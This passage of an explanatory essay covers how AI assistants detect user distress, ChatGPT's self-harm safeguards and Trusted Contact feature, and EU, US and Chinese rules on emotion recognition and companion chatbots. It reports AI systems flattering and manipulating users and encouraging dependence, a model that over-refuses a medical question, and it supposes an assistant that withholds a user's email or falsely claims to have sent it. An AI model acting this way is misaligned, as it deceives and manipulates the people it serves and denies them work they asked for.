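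The models' behaviour has not improved steadily. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. These notes and further training increased safe responses in difficult self-harm tests by 50% within long conversations and 39% across separate ones. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a decline. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase in tests with real users and released the model, promising to investigate the difference. Few real conversations are as hard as the simulated ones, so a test on ordinary traffic could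 easily miss a decline that affects only the worst cases.

Critics who think ChatGPT does too little can point to individual deaths. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in 2024, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It also said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

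Trusted Contact might have helped someone like her, but only if she had known about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and a colleague found that ChatGPT didn't mention the feature to a new user and at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. In focus groups run by a suicide prevention charity, people with experience of suicidal thoughts said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. A psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, since many believe they are a burden. Offering the feature to every user at sign-up would reach more of these people than a setting they have to find.

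The opposite complaint is that ChatGPT does too much. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, argues that "nannying" by companies afraid of lawsuits may lead the people most at risk to find workarounds. This is a journalist's opinion, but it describes a real risk. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone may stop confiding in it, and then it can't even give her a helpline number. A cautious model can also fail people who aren't in danger. For example, emotional wording led an unmodified Llama model to suggest crisis services instead of answering a medical question.

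The published figures can't settle this argument, because they measure whether replies followed OpenAI's guidelines, not what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact has seen "good adoption" but gave no number. It would help to know how many alerts have been sent, how many the contacts considered mistaken, and how many users stopped mentioning suicide after being warned that someone might be told.

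## What does the law require?

Adults who use ChatGPT can choose whether to name a trusted contact. Since July 2026, China has required companies that run companion chatbots to ask users for a guardian or emergency contact, and to contact that person if the user shows clear signs of suicide. In the European Union, an employer would usually break the law by using software to infer distress from workers' voices. Lawmakers fear both that companies will pry into people's feelings and that they will ignore someone in danger. Most rules address only one of these fears, so the same assistant can be banned from inferring distress in one place and required to notice it in another.

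### What counts as emotion recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's body or behaviour, such as a face scan. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) stresses that systems inferring emotions from anything else fall outside the definition. So an assistant that reads the angry email and concludes that its author is angry isn't doing emotion recognition under the Act, because it only used her words. It might be doing so if it drew the same conclusion from how she typed. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the European Commission's guidelines on the Act treat keystrokes as a source of emotion data, along with faces and voices.

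The Act's definition is odd because it covers a watch's stress score but not a sentence about feeling sad, which is the stronger signal. The stress score had almost no relation to how stressed students felt, while a sentence about feeling sad was enough to make warm language models give more wrong answers.

It's less clear whether a pulse is biometric data. The Act's definition includes physiological characteristics, which seem to include heartbeats. But *Recital 14*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, links the term to the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. That definition covers only data that can identify a particular person, so a company could argue that a stress score of 74 doesn't count because it identifies nobody. I doubt this argument would work, because the AI Act's own definition leaves out that condition and the same recital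 mentions recognising emotions as a use of biometric data.

According to *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* on ai-act-law.eu, the definition of an emotion recognition system doesn't include physical states such as pain or fatigue, so it doesn't cover, for example, systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. An assistant that infers from five hours of sleep that the woman is tired is therefore outside the definition, but it is probably covered if it infers that she is irritable.

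The recital does not list stress or any close equivalent. A company could argue that its stress score measures bodily arousal, and the score's weak link with felt stress would support that argument. But the definition depends on what a system is for, not on how well it works. A company that advertises the score as a guide to how users feel would have trouble convincing a regulator that it measures something else.

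### Bans, notices and dates

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines interpret it as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, but they aren't binding, and a court could decide that the ban also covers emotions inferred from text.

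The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the exceptions to the ban narrowly. General monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify as a medical or safety use, even if the employer calls it a wellbeing programme. Neither does software for detecting burnout or depression.

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* quotes the Act's "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations.

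These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them by 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, on exploiting vulnerability, and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
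| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products with their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The July amendments also gave companies more time to mark AI-generated content, but this extension doesn't cover the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duty to inform people about emotion recognition is therefore already in force. It falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which for a consumer assistant is probably the company that runs it.

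The deployer only has to give the notice clearly and no later than the first time the person encounters the system, so a single screen during setup might be enough. The notice doesn't have to explain what the system changed, so an assistant that softens an email without saying so could comply if its owner had read the notice about emotion recognition months before. Wei and colleagues proposed much more, with a persistent sign whenever an assistant uses body data.

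The bans on manipulation apply everywhere, including at home. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It covers techniques that have this distorting effect as well as those that aim for it, so it could apply to a model that learns to exploit tired users without anyone telling it to, although the word "purposefully" makes this open to dispute. Significant harm is harder to show. A companion app that says "one more thing" to gain an extra minute of chat is unlikely to cause it unless such appeals are frequent enough to damage the user's sleep or relationships.

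A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. As EPR summarises it, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, a list that doesn't include exhaustion. An assistant that waited until its user was short of sleep before recommending an expensive subscription might break the first ban, if the harm was large enough, but this one would be hard to apply.

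### Health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data. Sears and Zard (2023) point out that these don't explicitly include emotion data, which leaves developers unsure what to do. They do include health data, which the GDPR defines as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that data can fall into a special category even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly.

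Months of sleep and heart rate variability data probably count as health data once a company uses them to estimate stress or recovery. The source of the data matters less here than under the AI Act. Even if the assistant bases both notes on the woman's messages, a note that she is annoyed with her colleague is probably ordinary personal data, while a note that she has seemed hopeless for three weeks is probably health data.

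A company needs a specific legal ground to process health data, and for a consumer assistant the obvious one is explicit consent. Consent must be for a particular purpose, so a broad default permission to use health data in any conversation is legally risky. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU's institutions were still negotiating them when the AI Act amendments took effect.

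### Wellness products and the gap in American privacy law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains that the agency doesn't intend to examine low-risk products that only promote a healthy lifestyle. Sleep and stress management count as general wellness. Under the guidance, a wearable can estimate heart rate variability without piercing the skin, show trends and relate them to "sleep, activity, stress, recovery", provided the company intends the numbers only for wellness.

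Software that records sleep, work and exercise can stay within the policy if its maker claims that tracking them may help people live well with anxiety as part of a healthy lifestyle, but not if its maker claims that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The software can also tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but the message can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend a treatment.

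An assistant that notices two months of broken sleep and gloomy messages therefore takes less legal risk if it suggests seeing a doctor than if it mentions depression. That caution is sensible given how poor mood detection is, but the user gets a vaguer warning even when the assistant has good reason to be specific.

The FDA adds that covering a product under the policy doesn't establish that it is safe or effective. The agency asks companies to validate values that mimic those used in clinics, such as blood pressure. A stress score from 0 to 100 doesn't resemble any clinical measurement, so a company can probably sell one under this policy without showing that it tracks anything users would recognise as stress.

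Privacy law leaves a similar gap. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a company that sells a health-tracking ring or a chatbot directly to the public. If a patient sends her hospital records to an assistant, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but usually not the assistant's. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that break their privacy promises, and many health apps have to report data breaches, but neither limits what an assistant may infer.

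Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, fills much of this gap for consumers there. It covers vital signs, bodily measurements and health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. It needs separate consent to share them and a signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue companies that violate the Act. Whether an assistant needs consent to collect sleep data, for example, depends largely on the user's request, since giving sleep advice plainly requires those data and sending an email doesn't.

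### Companion chatbots and the duty to notice a crisis

New York and California have passed laws on chatbots that simulate a relationship. Both require operators to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish their protocols. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break.

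Neither law was written with email assistants in mind. New York defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions to personalise later ones, asks emotion-based questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts bots used only for certain purposes, including productivity.

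Asking a user how she feels is usually better than guessing from her pulse, but unprompted questions about feelings are part of what makes an assistant a companion under New York law. This gives a company that wants to avoid the law a reason to keep the inference and drop the question. It would be a poor reason, because the law's duties are light and any assistant that talks to millions of people should have a plan for suicidal users anyway.

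States can also use ordinary consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends.

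OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will add more safeguards, but conceded that no system can be perfect (the longer statement is in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. Levy also reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, although a few may talk to it for hours. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

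The states still have to prove their allegations. But their legal theory only requires showing that a company's product differed from what it promised, so they don't need a law about emotion recognition. A firm that advertised an assistant that "knows when you're stressed" could face the same kind of claim, and the published evidence on stress scores would weaken its defence.

### China's final rules drop the duty to assess emotions

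China's first draft went further than either. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), published in late December, would have required providers of human-like interactive AI to be able to recognise users' states, to assess their emotions and dependence on the product, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly raised suicide, a human would have had to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation beyond its early focus on controlling content.

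The final measures appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation into Japanese, shows that they omit both the general duty to assess emotions and the human takeover. Article 13 now requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy. A provider that discovers extreme mood swings must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

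It is debatable whether a provider still has to look for distress. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that platforms must "detect emotional distress", but the wording of Article 13 is weaker. Still, a provider that never looked would struggle to comply, because it has to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and its safety assessment must cover how it identifies people in extreme situations. In practice, a provider probably no longer has to score every user's mood all the time.

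A company could meet both the Chinese and the European rules by responding to users' explicit messages and not using data from their watches. The crisis duties in China and New York can be triggered by what a user writes, while the EU's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data.

Other articles bar providers from flattering users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Providers also may not obstruct a user who wants to leave by continuing the interaction, which is almost exactly what the companion apps do when they appeal to users at goodbye. Unlike the EU's ban, this rule does not require proof of significant harm.

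China's fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm. The fine for breaking one of the EU's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which a large company would fear much more than a fine.

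*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. According to the paper, American law treats users as rational people who can choose their own relationships with AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China assumes that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design. The contrast is fair, but the final Chinese text moved slightly towards the American approach by dropping the duty to assess everyone's emotions.

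### One assistant in three settings

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a watch's sleep and stress data, drafts emails, and sometimes asks how its user is doing.

At home, the woman with the angry email can use the assistant legally in all three places. In the EU, the company should get her explicit consent for the health data and, if the stress score counts as emotion recognition, tell her that the system is operating. In the United States, it can probably stay within the FDA's wellness policy if it makes no medical claims. In China, the rules that apply depend on whether the assistant provides continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins list work assistants as exempt, but only if they don't involve such interaction, so a work assistant that also comforts her every evening could lose the exemption.

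None of these rules would clearly stop the assistant from holding her email until morning because of her stress score. If she asked it to send the email and it pretended it had, consumer protection law might help her, but a polite refusal would mostly be a matter between her and the company.

If her employer supplies the same assistant, using the stress score to infer her emotions becomes illegal in the EU, even if she consents. The company could remove the score and keep the rest. The assistant could still warn a driver who has slept only four hours, because fatigue isn't an emotion, and respond to a worker who writes that she wants to die. It is less clear whether the ban applies if she brings her own watch and assistant to work. The ban exists largely because employers have power over workers, which suggests that private use should be allowed as long as her manager can't see the results.

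In the United States, using the assistant at work can reduce the user's legal protection. Washington's health data law doesn't cover people acting in an employment context, and New York's companion law exempts systems that businesses use for employee productivity. Federal disability law limits the medical questions employers can ask, but nothing there resembles the EU's ban. China's rules cover services offered to the public, so Latham & Watkins thinks an assistant for internal use would probably fall outside them.

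A 15-year-old gets the most protection, though how much varies widely by jurisdiction. In the EU, her school can't use the assistant to infer her emotions from the watch, but her parents can buy the assistant for her. Her age counts as a vulnerability, so a design that exploits it and causes significant harm is illegal. Each EU country sets the age, between 13 and 16, at which she can consent to an online service using her data. California would require break reminders if the assistant counts as a companion and the company knows her age. In China, a covered provider would have to take effective steps to identify her as a minor, switch her to a special mode with time limits, and let her parents see a summary of her use. It could not offer her a virtual boyfriend, although an earlier draft of the rules would have allowed this with a guardian's consent.

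Suppose she writes that she is going to kill herself. A covered provider in New York would have to refer her to a crisis service. A covered provider in China would also have to contact her guardian promptly, even if she had asked it not to. The AI Act does not specifically require a provider to respond to her. If the only sign were three nights of bad sleep recorded by her watch, neither the New York nor the Chinese rule would clearly apply.
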